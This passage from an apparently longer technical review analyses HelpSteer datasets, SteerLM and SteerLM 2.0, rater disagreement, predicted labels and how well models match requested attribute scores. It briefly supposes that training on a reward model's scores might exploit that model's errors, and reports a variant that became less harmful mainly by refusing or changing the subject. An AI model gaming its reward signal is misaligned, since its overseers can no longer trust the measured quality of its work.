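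*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors had worked on HelpSteer2, examined the individual ratings, including those for responses that HelpSteer2 excluded. It treated the difference between a rater's helpfulness scores for two responses as a preference. In 24% of about 12,000 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 15%, some raters favored one response by at least two points and others favored the other by at least two points.

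Kappa for these score differences was 0.389. The initial kappa of 0.465 was for single ratings, so comparing the two cannot show whether agreement on ratings rose or fell.

Three of the researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% |
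| Errors in a response | 24% |
| Unclear prompt | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% |

In one pair, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other acted as one by showing a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, so a rater who disliked one response was not necessarily wrong.

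These results suggest that the filter removed a good deal of honest disagreement. However, the researchers inferred the causes of the disagreement without asking the raters for their reasons, and they agreed moderately with each other about those causes (kappa of 0.58). For example, a rater who appears to dislike a long response may have noticed an error in it.

A reward model trained on combined ratings can become overconfident. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by regression on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, then tested it on 500 pairs held back from training. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two scores when no rater opposed the majority's preference. The gap was still 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, compared with 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. Training on each rating separately made the gaps smaller,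 but Zhang and colleagues report that the model still could not properly distinguish disagreement among raters from agreement.

### Why did HelpSteer2 produce a better reward model?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. One of the datasets was Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated.

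| | HelpSteer | Open Assistant | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 59.7 | 59.2 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 56.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning | 54.9 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| Overall | 66.1 | 79.1 | 88.8 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 22.7-point gap between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 to the quality of the new data. But better agreement between raters cannot explain the whole gap, because the prompts and responses changed too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues treat prompts and responses as confounding factors, and compare training methods only on identical sets of both.

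The Reasoning scores show how much the content of the data can matter. The HelpSteer model scored 54.9, barely above chance, while the Open Assistant model came within a point of HelpSteer2 without its filtered ratings. HelpSteer focused on tasks such as summarising a supplied text or extracting information from it, which may have taught the model little about judging mathematics and code.

HelpSteer2 also had responses from a wider range of models, and its helpfulness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with 0.98 in HelpSteer. Larger differences in quality give a reward model more to learn from. Part of the gap between the two reward models' RewardBench scores may also come from the choice of attribute weights. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, but they do not report whether they ran a separate search for the HelpSteer model.

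More consistent ratings are a more plausible explanation for the gain on Chat-Hard, because random error in the labels can easily hide the small differences between good and great responses. The models trained on HelpSteer, Open Assistant and Anthropic's HH-RLHF all scored below 60 there, while the HelpSteer2 model scored 80.3. HelpSteer2's stronger responses may also have helped, since they gave the model more good and excellent answers to compare. Training one model on the filtered HelpSteer2 ratings and another on all the original ratings of the same responses would separate the two explanations.

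## How SteerLM trains on predicted attributes

Filtering out ratings that disagree is one way to make labels more consistent. In SteerLM, Dong and colleagues instead trained a model on human ratings, then replaced the ratings with the model's predictions. They argue that the predictions contain less noise and put strict and lenient raters on a common scale. This is only partly true, because the model also learns any bias the raters share.

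### The four steps

The ratings come from Open Assistant. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies and rated one another's messages on five-point scales. Dong and colleagues chose seven of the dataset's 13 attributes and converted each value to a whole number from 0 to 9. They then wrote the numbers for each response as a line of text, such as this one from their paper:

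`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

A response with these labels is very funny but only of middling quality.

The first step is to train the attribute prediction model. A language model with 43 billion parameters reads a prompt and a response and learns to write the label line. The loss is the usual one for text:

`loss = -Σ log P(label token | prompt, response, earlier label tokens)`

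In the second step, this model labels the training data. Dong and colleagues used it to relabel the Open Assistant responses, which already had human ratings, and to label 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, which had no attribute ratings. The model generates labels by greedy decoding, which means it always outputs the most probable token.

The third step is attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, which starts again from the original 43-billion-parameter model. The label line now comes before the response, and the model learns to write the response:

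`loss = -Σ log P(response token | prompt, labels, earlier response tokens)`

Training on predicted attributes is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with one extra line in the prompt. Unlike reinforcement learning, it does not require the model to write new responses during training. But the loss does not measure whether the responses the model writes later earn the requested scores.

In the fourth step, the fine-tuned model produces more training data. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of labels in the data that had a quality of 9. They paired the training prompts with combinations drawn at random from this list and had the model write several responses to each prompt. The attribute prediction model scored the responses, and the language model then trained on them with those scores, so a response requested at a quality of 9 but scored 7 became an example of a 7.

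A user steers the finished model by writing the label line. For their main tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other five attributes to 0. A game developer could raise toxicity to get dialogue for a rude character.

### Why poor responses are useful training data

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to copy every example, including the poor ones. When each response is labelled with its scores, the model learns to imitate the poor ones when the requested score is low.

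Suppose the training responses to one kind of question are either vague or specific:

| | Share of all responses | Chance of a 9 for quality | Share of responses with a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Specific | 30% | 60% | 72% |

Without labels, the model would learn to give a specific answer 30% of the time. With labels, it would learn to do so 72% of the time when the user asks for a 9. In general:

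`P(response | prompt, labels) ∝ P(response | prompt) × P(labels | prompt, response)`

Training only on responses labeled 9 would also produce specific answers 72% of the time, so the lower-rated responses don't change the target. They help because top-rated text is scarce. A response labeled 4 can still teach the model facts, vocabulary and how to lay out a recipe, and comparing 4s with 9s may make it clearer what a 9 requires. These benefits depend on accurate labels, because if bad responses are labeled 9, the model learns to write bad responses when asked for good ones.

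### Earlier work on conditioning on reward

The idea comes from reinforcement learning. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that actions with a mediocre result are ideal examples of how to get that result. They trained a model to choose actions from the situation and a target reward. They then ran the model with high targets, relabelled each attempt with the reward it had earned, and trained again. SteerLM's fourth step is one round of the same loop. Kumar and colleagues found that some versions worked well but fell significantly short of the best reinforcement learning methods. They credit Schmidhuber, and Srivastava and colleagues, with developing a closely related algorithm at the same time.

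The Decision Transformer (2021), which Dong and colleagues cite, applied this idea with a transformer, the type of network used for language models. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to fine-tune a language model. The method sorts many texts written by the model into equal-sized groups by reward and gives each group its own token. The model trains to write each text given its group's token, then writes new texts with the top group's token, and the cycle repeats. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 3.5%, while PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced it to 4.4%.

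Quark's labels are relative. With five groups, the top token marks the best fifth of the texts so far, so its meaning changes as the model improves. A score of 9 in SteerLM is supposed to keep the same meaning.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two limits of conditioning on reward. First, a model asked for a reward far above any in its training data has to extrapolate. SteerLM avoids this for the quality attribute as long as some training responses have a score of 9. Second, when results depend partly on luck, asking for a high reward favours actions that sometimes do very well over actions with the best average result.

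Ratings also depend partly on luck, because a response may get a strict rater or a lenient one. Suppose cautious answers always get an 8, while bold answers get a 9 from half of raters and a 3 from the other half. A model trained on single ratings would write only bold answers when asked for a 9, even though bold answers average 6. SteerLM therefore especially needs labels that do not depend on who rated the response.

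### Does prediction put raters on a common scale?

Dong and colleagues identify two problems with ratings by volunteers and crowd workers. Some raters misread the instructions, lack the expertise to judge a response or have limited language skills. Some also rate more harshly than others. Dong and colleagues argue that a model trained on everyone's ratings can reduce both problems.

Both problems are real, and the studies of translation raters and PRISM participants show that raters differ in strictness. Dong and colleagues cite other projects for this point and did not measure how much strictness varied in Open Assistant.

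Prediction should average out differences in how strictly volunteers score, because the attribute prediction model receives no information about who rated a response. If a strict volunteer gives one response a 5 and a lenient volunteer gives a very similar one a 9, the model can't attribute the difference to the volunteers. Over thousands of ratings, it learns how volunteers typically score such responses.

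This works only if raters' severity is unrelated to the content they rate. Open Assistant covers 35 languages, and volunteers rate messages in languages they know. If Spanish speakers were more lenient than English speakers, the model could learn to predict higher scores for Spanish text. The typical standard also depends on who rated most. Köpf and colleagues report that a small number of volunteers contributed a significant share of the dataset, so the model may mainly learn how those people rate.

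There was also less variation in rater severity to remove than the argument suggests. Köpf and colleagues' published settings called for three reviews per reply, and the dataset has about 2.9 ratings per message. The original values were probably averages of several ratings, since they were fractions between 0 and 1. If the severity of individual raters has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average severity of three raters has a standard deviation of only 0.58 points.

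Averaging more ratings from the same group cannot remove a bias that most of the group shares. In a survey of 270 Open Assistant volunteers, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's Discord channel, so it may not represent all volunteers. If most volunteers liked a confident tone, the model would learn to give confident responses higher scores.

The project's rules also shaped the scale. Raters had to judge quality by how well a message followed the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness as the priorities. Under those guidelines, replies about medicine, law or chemistry should include warnings. A predicted 9 therefore reflects Open Assistant's rules, and another project might consider the same warnings unnecessary.

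Drift in how strictly volunteers rate averages out if it is unrelated to content. But if volunteers became stricter over several months and most of the coding questions arrived late, the model would learn to score answers about code too low. Köpf and colleagues report that the website and the collection settings changed during the project, but they do not examine whether the ratings changed too.

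The meaning of a rating also depends on when the volunteers gave it. People submitted about 95% of the messages in the dataset, so in early 2023 a 9 probably meant "excellent for an answer by a volunteer". The prediction model applies that standard to any response, so it may give high scores to nearly everything a much stronger language model writes. Dong and colleagues claim that SteerLM needs only one round of data collection because people rate each response on an absolute scale, whereas reinforcement learning needs new comparisons as the language model improves. But one round is enough only if the old scale can still separate good responses from excellent ones.

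A fixed model with greedy decoding labels responses more consistently than people do, because it gives the same response the same labels every time.

However, the prediction model's errors are harder to average out than human ones. When a few volunteers overrate answers with long lists, other volunteers' ratings of similar answers dilute the error, but a prediction model with the same bias applies it throughout the training data. The language model then learns to write long lists when asked for a 9. Generating new responses in the fourth step doesn't correct this, because the same prediction model scores them.

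### The most probable label is not the average

Greedy decoding picks the most probable label, which can differ a lot from the average rating. Suppose lenient raters would give a certain kind of response a 9, strict raters would give it a 6, and each label comes from one rater:

| Share of ratings from lenient raters | Average rating | Most probable label |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.65 | 9 |
| 45% | 7.35 | 6 |

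A small change in who rates the responses moves the label by three points, while the average hardly changes. The predicted label follows the larger group of raters rather than a compromise between the two groups. Averaging three ratings before training would reduce the drop in the most probable label to one point, from 8 to 7.

Greedy decoding can also discard minority opinions. If a third of raters find a response very funny and the rest don't find it funny at all, a model trained on single ratings would label it `humor:0`. The language model would then learn to give this response when a user asks for no humour.

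The attributes also affect one another, because the model writes the quality label first and then predicts helpfulness given that label. When a response is on the border between two quality levels, choosing the higher one also makes a high helpfulness label more likely. So the labels look consistent even if raters disagreed about the response.

### SteerLM against ChatGPT 3.5

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 prompts on topics including general knowledge, writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, GPT-4 scored a response from SteerLM and one from ChatGPT 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the order of the responses can affect the scores, Dong and colleagues repeated this with the order swapped and averaged the results.

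SteerLM scored 655.75 in total (8.20 per prompt) and ChatGPT 3.5 scored 629.25 (7.87 per prompt), so SteerLM's total was 104.2% of ChatGPT's. Guanaco 65B, an open model also trained on Open Assistant data, reached 102.4%. Repeating the evaluation on the same responses changed the percentages by at most 0.2 points, but that does not show how much they would change with other prompts.

Twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background also ranked the responses of these three models without knowing which model wrote which. Each volunteer ranked responses to 20 prompts. Dong and colleagues converted the rankings to Elo ratings, which start at 1000, rise with each win and fall with each loss. SteerLM finished at 1040, ChatGPT 3.5 at 981 and Guanaco at 977, giving SteerLM an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT.

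The human evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95% intervals overlap widely, from 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and from 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT. With one judgement on each of 80 prompts, a win rate would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so a 59% win rate could easily occur between equally good models. Using several volunteers per prompt reduces the error, but only partly, because they all read the same responses.

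Length may explain part of SteerLM's lead. Its responses averaged 1,906 characters, and GPT-4 tends to favour long responses. Dong and colleagues compared SteerLM's lead over its closest rival in each evaluation, 74 Elo points with GPT-4 and 59 with people, and concluded that the bias was slight. Comparing the leads over each rival separately gives a different impression:

| Rival | Rival's average length in characters | SteerLM's lead with GPT-4 as judge | SteerLM's lead with human judges |
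|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1,193 | 116 | 59 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1,648 | 74 | 63 |

SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT, which wrote much shorter responses, was about half as large when humans judged the responses as when GPT-4 did. Its lead over Guanaco was only slightly smaller. A GPT-4 preference for longer responses would explain this pattern, but the ratings are uncertain enough that it could also be due to chance.

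The test is also dated. The competing model and the judge are both OpenAI models from the early years of chatbots, and 80 prompts without follow-up questions cover little of what people now ask language models to do. The comparison between versions of SteerLM is more informative because it tests the method.

### Human labels against predicted labels

Dong and colleagues built up the method one part at a time and compared each version with ChatGPT 3.5 on the same 80 prompts:

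| Version | Its score | ChatGPT's score | Percentage of ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant responses without labels | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7 |
| With human labels | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2 |
| Only top-quality responses, human labels | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1 |
| With predicted labels | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7 |
| Adding HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7 |
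| Adding the model's own responses | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2 |

Adding human labels produced by far the largest gain, 16.5 percentage points. The responses did not change, so the language model must have learned something useful from the labels. But the version without labels was an easy baseline to beat, because it imitated good and bad responses alike.

The version trained only on top-quality responses is a harder baseline to beat. It used just 3,400 responses, all with the highest human quality rating, so the model could not learn from the quality label which responses were better. It still scored slightly higher than the version trained with human labels on all the responses. Learning from poor responses therefore worked no better than discarding them when the labels came from humans.

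Predicted labels raised the result from 98.1% to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues cite this 4.6-point gain as support for their argument about calibration. They do not specify whether the version with predicted labels used only the top-quality responses or all of them. If it used all of them, the fairer comparison is with 96.2%, and the gain is 6.5 points. Predicted labels did better in either case, and they may have made the poor responses useful.

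The result does not show why predicted labels did better. Prediction may have removed differences in how harshly volunteers rated, as Dong and colleagues suggest, or only random errors by individual raters. The prediction model is also a large language model, so it may have recognised factual errors that volunteers missed. Or it may have linked quality to length more consistently than the volunteers did, which would have led to longer responses and higher scores from GPT-4. Dong and colleagues do not report response lengths for these versions. A useful test would be to train on human ratings corrected for each volunteer's harshness. If that closed most of the gap, differences in harshness would be the likely explanation.

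The smaller gains at the end of the table are less convincing. Adding the two extra datasets raised the percentage from 102.7 to 103.7, but only because ChatGPT's score fell further than SteerLM's, which fell by 3.75 points. The model's own responses then added 0.5 points. Dong and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

ChatGPT's scores also show that GPT-4 was not rating on an absolute scale. ChatGPT scored 663.50 against the weakest version of SteerLM and 623.25 against one of the strongest. If ChatGPT's responses were the same each time, as is normal with this benchmark, GPT-4 scored them about half a point lower per prompt against the stronger version. Range-frequency theory predicts the same effect of context on human ratings.

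### What HelpSteer changed

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues simplified the method and used it to train the language model Llama 2 70B. They shortened the scale to 0 to 4 and used nine attributes. Quality, toxicity, humour and creativity came from Open Assistant, and the other five from HelpSteer's ratings. In NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for this version, the user sets quality and HelpSteer's five attributes to 4, and toxicity, humour and creativity to 0.

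Wang and colleagues also switched to regression to predict the labels, so a small change in the mix of raters no longer causes a label to change abruptly. They fine-tuned the language model only on Open Assistant responses and dropped the fourth step because its gains had been minimal.

They tested the result on MT Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses GPT-4 to score the responses from 1 to 10. These versions trained on the same prompts and responses and differed only in their labels:

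| Labels used in fine-tuning | MT Bench score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 604 |
| Open Assistant's four attributes | 6.90 | 825 |
| HelpSteer's five attributes | 7.36 | 1,022 |
| All nine | 7.54 | 1,193 |
| All except correctness | 6.92 | 1,175 |

The score rises with length in the first four rows, so GPT-4's preference for long responses could again explain part of the gain. The last row suggests that this preference can't explain all of it. Without the correctness label, responses were almost as long, but the score fell by 0.62.

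Wang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF. It scored 7.21 and needed about five times as much computation. Twelve volunteers preferred SteerLM's responses 62.9% of the time over that model's and 57.5% of the time over those of Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat.

These results strengthen the case for training on attribute labels, but they do not show whether predicted labels are better than human ratings. Wang and colleagues had no human labels for correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity on the responses they used for fine-tuning, because Open Assistant's volunteers never rated these attributes.

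## Making the output match the requested scores

Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning does not score what the model writes, so a model asked for "helpfulness:4" may produce a response that scores only 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *HelpSteer2* and propose SteerLM 2.0, a new version of the method, to fix it.

### Measuring adherence

Adherence is the match between the scores a user requests and the scores the responses receive. Suppose a user requests four levels of helpfulness from two models, many times each, and the responses get these average scores:

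| Requested | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Both models write better responses when the user asks for a higher score, but Model A's average scores differ from the requested scores by a mean of 0.8 points, compared with 0.35 for Model B. A test that checks only the direction of change would not detect this difference. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several HelpSteer attributes at once, reports the share of targeted attributes that improve over the unsteered response. By that measure, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as a success even if the user wanted a 4.

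The result also depends on what measures the scores. The attribute prediction model that labelled the training data is the cheapest choice and uses the same scale as the labels. But if it overrates long lists, a language model that has learned to write long lists will appear to match the requested scores well.

Another model may not share those errors, but its scale may not match the labels. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a response shows the target attributes, ignoring factual errors. A 7 on that scale has no obvious equivalent among labels from 0 to 4.

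People are the best judges of whether a response helps them, but if a panel scores every response a point too low, a model that matches the requested scores exactly will seem to miss them all.

Wang and colleagues generated some of the HelpSteer2 responses by giving SteerLM models random labels, and annotators then rated the responses. They could have used these ratings to test how closely the responses matched the requested labels, but they do not report this comparison.

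### The target distribution

SteerLM 2.0 starts from Bayes' rule, in the same form as in the last section. For a prompt x, a response y and requested scores a:

`P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)`

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the response when the prompt contains no labels. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the response earns the requested scores.

The original SteerLM would also learn this distribution if its training data contained enough suitable examples of every request. SteerLM 2.0 instead has the model write responses, calculates the right-hand side for them, and trains the model towards the result.

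The calculation needs a probability for each rating, but the regression reward model returns a single number, such as 3.5. Wang and colleagues convert it with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. They divide the predicted score by 4 to get r, then set the distribution's two parameters:

`alpha = 24r`

`beta = 24 - alpha`

The mean of this distribution is r, and the total of 24 determines its spread. Wang and colleagues chose 24 to match the distribution of the training data. For a predicted score of 2, this total gives a standard deviation of 0.4 points on the original scale.

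The probability of a rating is the area under the curve between that rating's lower and upper boundaries. Wang and colleagues do not specify the boundaries. If they lie halfway between ratings, the method gives these probabilities:

| Predicted score | Rating of 1 | Rating of 2 | Rating of 3 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 0.1% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 8.6% | 85.5% | 5.9% |
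| 3.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 56.2% |

When the user asks for a 4, a response with a predicted score of 3.5 therefore counts nearly ten times as much as one with a predicted score of 3.0, if the plain model is equally likely to write both.

### Weighting the samples

Training begins with a model fine-tuned by the original SteerLM method. This model writes ten responses to each prompt, all for the same requested scores. Each response gets an importance weight:

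`w = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Q'(y | a, x)`

Q' is the probability the model assigned to the response when writing it. Dividing by Q' corrects for how often each response turns up. If the model is twice as likely to write one response as another, that response will appear about twice as often among the samples, so each copy should count half as much. The method then divides the weights for each prompt by their sum so that they add up to 1.

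The next step subtracts a baseline from each weight. The baseline is the response's probability under the current model, divided by Q' and normalised in the same way. With w' and b' for the normalised weight and baseline, the gradient of the loss is:

`gradient = -Σ (w' - b') × ∇ log Q(y | a, x)`

Q is the current model's probability for the response. Training makes a response more likely if its coefficient (w' - b') is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without the baseline b', every coefficient would be positive, even for the worst response. Subtracting it reduces random variation in the updates without changing the target.

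Suppose the model writes three responses, and P(y | x) / Q' is the same for all of them. At the first step, the current model is still the one that wrote the responses, so each baseline is one third:

| Response | Probability of requested scores | Normalised weight | First baseline | First coefficient | Later baseline | Later coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.333 | +0.267 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
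| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.333 | -0.033 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.333 | -0.233 | 0.2 | -0.1 |

The first update makes A more likely and C much less likely. It also lowers B slightly, because B's weight is just below a third. The last two columns show a possible later stage, when the model already favours A and the coefficients are smaller. The coefficients reach zero when the baselines equal the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking progress with the sum of w' × log(w' / b'), which falls from 0.20 to 0.04 in this example.

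The ratio P(y | x) / Q' can change the result. If A's ratio were a quarter of the others', the three weights would be 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18, and A's first coefficient would be -0.06. A would still be the most likely to earn the requested scores, but the model would already generate it more often than the target distribution requires.

Real ratios can differ far more than this, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A ratio of 1.01 per token grows to about 20 over 300 tokens, so a single response could receive most of the weight.

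### Why the target can still miss the request

Even a model that matched the SteerLM 2.0 target exactly would not always produce responses with the requested scores. Suppose that, for a hard question, 99.9% of the plain model's responses have a predicted helpfulness of 2.5 and 0.1% have 3.5. If a user asks for a 4, the probabilities in the Beta table give the weaker responses a total weight of 0.999 × 0.0012 and the better ones 0.001 × 0.562, so the target distribution still produces a 2.5 about two-thirds of the time.

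Normalising the weights also removes information about the absolute size of the probabilities. If the three responses in the worked example had probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the coefficients would be the same. Training would still make A more likely, even though none of the three responses would be likely to earn the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 uses absolute scores to calculate the weights, but each update depends on how the samples for one prompt compare with one another.

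Wang and colleagues also trained the model on only one combination of requested scores, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. They note that, in theory, training should cover many combinations, but they aimed to produce good responses. This stage therefore gave the model no practice at writing a response that deserves a 2 for helpfulness.

### The 2024 results

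Wang and colleagues tested SteerLM 2.0 on Llama 3 70B. The training prompts came from Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them written by language models. They sampled responses to 20,000 of the prompts, trained the model, then repeated the process with the improved model. The table compares the results with those of other methods applied to the same base model. Arena Hard consists of 500 difficult user questions, and GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4.

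| Method | MT Bench | Arena Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 38.8 | 1,523 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 39.1 | 1,472 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 1,497 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, but only 0.11 points above the original SteerLM, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for this benchmark. They used MT Bench to help choose which saved version of a model to keep, so the scores may be slightly too high. On Arena Hard, all three SteerLM models scored about the same as plain fine-tuning, with margins of error of about 2.5 points. Iterative DPO, the two-stage version described earlier, scored 3.4 points higher than the second round of SteerLM 2.0.

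Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM does well on MT Bench because the benchmark's prompts often contain several requirements. Ten similar responses that differ in small mistakes could teach the model to avoid those mistakes. They did not test this explanation separately.

None of these benchmarks measures adherence. A model can write better answers without matching its labels more closely, and neither the main results nor the appendices compare requested scores with measured ones. The comparison would have been easy, since the reward model had to score every sampled response during training. If the average predicted helpfulness had moved closer to 4 after each round, adherence would have improved, at least as measured by the reward model.

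SteerLM 2.0 also loses much of the original SteerLM's simplicity. It took 1,184 node-hours (each node had eight GPUs), compared with 656 for iterative DPO and 32 for PPO. Much of the time for SteerLM 2.0 and iterative DPO went into inefficient text generation, so better software would reduce both figures.

The original labels helped more when the training data was less consistent in quality. With Open Assistant data, SteerLM raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44, a gain of 0.69 points, compared with 0.21 for Daring Anteater. Wang and colleagues point out that Open Assistant's responses vary widely in quality, while most of Daring Anteater's are good. A model learns less from labels when nearly all the examples deserve similar scores.

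### Labels in words and numbers

An experiment in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring adherence. The team trained a small language model on prompts from HH-RLHF. In each round, the model wrote responses and GPT-3.5 sorted them into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". The model then trained on the responses with their categories as labels. In later rounds, the team asked it for new responses in the best category.

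Their method, ALT, puts the category in the prompt as words. For comparison, they built a version of SteerLM that uses numbers, with "harmful:0,helpful:2" for the best category. With words, responses in the best category rose by 49% and harmful responses fell by 50%. With numbers, the model produced no more responses in either of the two helpful categories than before this training. It became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

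The version with numbers also wrote text with very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. When a user asked how to prank a sister by filling her shampoo bottle, this version repeatedly claimed that the sister was "not actually a person who is living in the world". But high perplexity alone does not prove that a text is bad. The responses people preferred in HH-RLHF had a perplexity of about 190, so high that Abadal Lloret and colleagues left them off the chart.

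Their version differs from the original SteerLM in several ways:

| | Original SteerLM | Version in the ALT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Model trained on human ratings | GPT-3.5 categories converted to numbers |
| Language model | 43 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
| Attributes | Seven, from 0 to 9 | Harmfulness and helpfulness, with two and three levels |
| Training responses | Mostly existing ones, then one round of the model's own | The model's own, over 20 rounds |

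The experiment therefore does not show that the original method makes language models incoherent. Repeatedly training a small model on its own responses could amplify errors that a single round of fine-tuning on existing text would not amplify. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, although ALT stayed close to it under the same conditions.

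The comparison between words and numbers is fairer, because both versions used the same judge and training procedure. A language model has already learned from its earlier training that "very helpful" is better than "helpful", but it still has to learn what "helpful:2" means. Words also worked better in another of their experiments, where replacing Quark's special reward tokens with phrases such as "nontoxic" reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.148 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1.

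### How closely newer models follow requests

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the distance between what a user requested and what a model wrote. They asked language models to change the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety or length of texts. They scored each attribute from 0 to 1 with fixed formulas, so the scores did not depend on human raters or a reward model.

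Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality, but the model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. The distance from the target is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.28. Chang and colleagues divide this error into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the model made only half the change.
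- Orthogonality measures side effects, as the unrequested change divided by the total change. Here it is 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.71.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing target levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so side effects made up a large part of the changes. Larger models were generally more accurate about the size of a change but produced almost as many side effects. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

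Requests that went against common patterns were harder to meet. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when asked to make a text harder to read and more formal, or easier to read and less formal, but 0.535 when the two attributes had to move in opposite directions. A SteerLM model might have similar trouble with an unusual set of labels, such as high complexity with low verbosity.

Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, penalizing distance from the target. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Choosing the best of 128 responses from the untrained model reduced it only to 0.210. Most of the gain came from changing the text by the right amount, since average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model did better on that measure because it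 copied the source text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which avoids side effects but ignores the request.

This is good evidence that direct training can improve adherence, at least for attributes that a formula can measure. Helpfulness has no such formula, so training would have to rely on a reward model and might exploit its errors. The requests also used words such as "slightly" and "much" rather than numeric labels, so some of the miscalibration may reflect different ideas of what "slightly" means.

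In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found that words in the prompt gave limited control over the intensity of emotions. When the prompt included example texts, GPT-4o judged that Llama 3.1 8B expressed the requested emotion in 84.6% of responses at medium intensity and 87.3% at high intensity. These figures measure how often the emotion was recognisable and don't measure its strength.

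Adding a direction for the emotion to the model's hidden states gave smoother control but made the writing less fluent. In one version, raising the strength from 3 to 5 increased the success rate from 50.3% to 74.5% and lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5. Human annotators ranked the steering methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did, although their absolute scores varied. People may therefore agree more readily on which method follows requests better than on what score a particular response deserves.

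### Why not ask for a 4 on every attribute?

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues requested a 4 on all five attributes. For HelpSteer2, they lowered complexity and verbosity to 2 because this produced better responses, though they do not publish the comparison. They attribute the change to HelpSteer2's responses being more complex than HelpSteer's and about three times as long.

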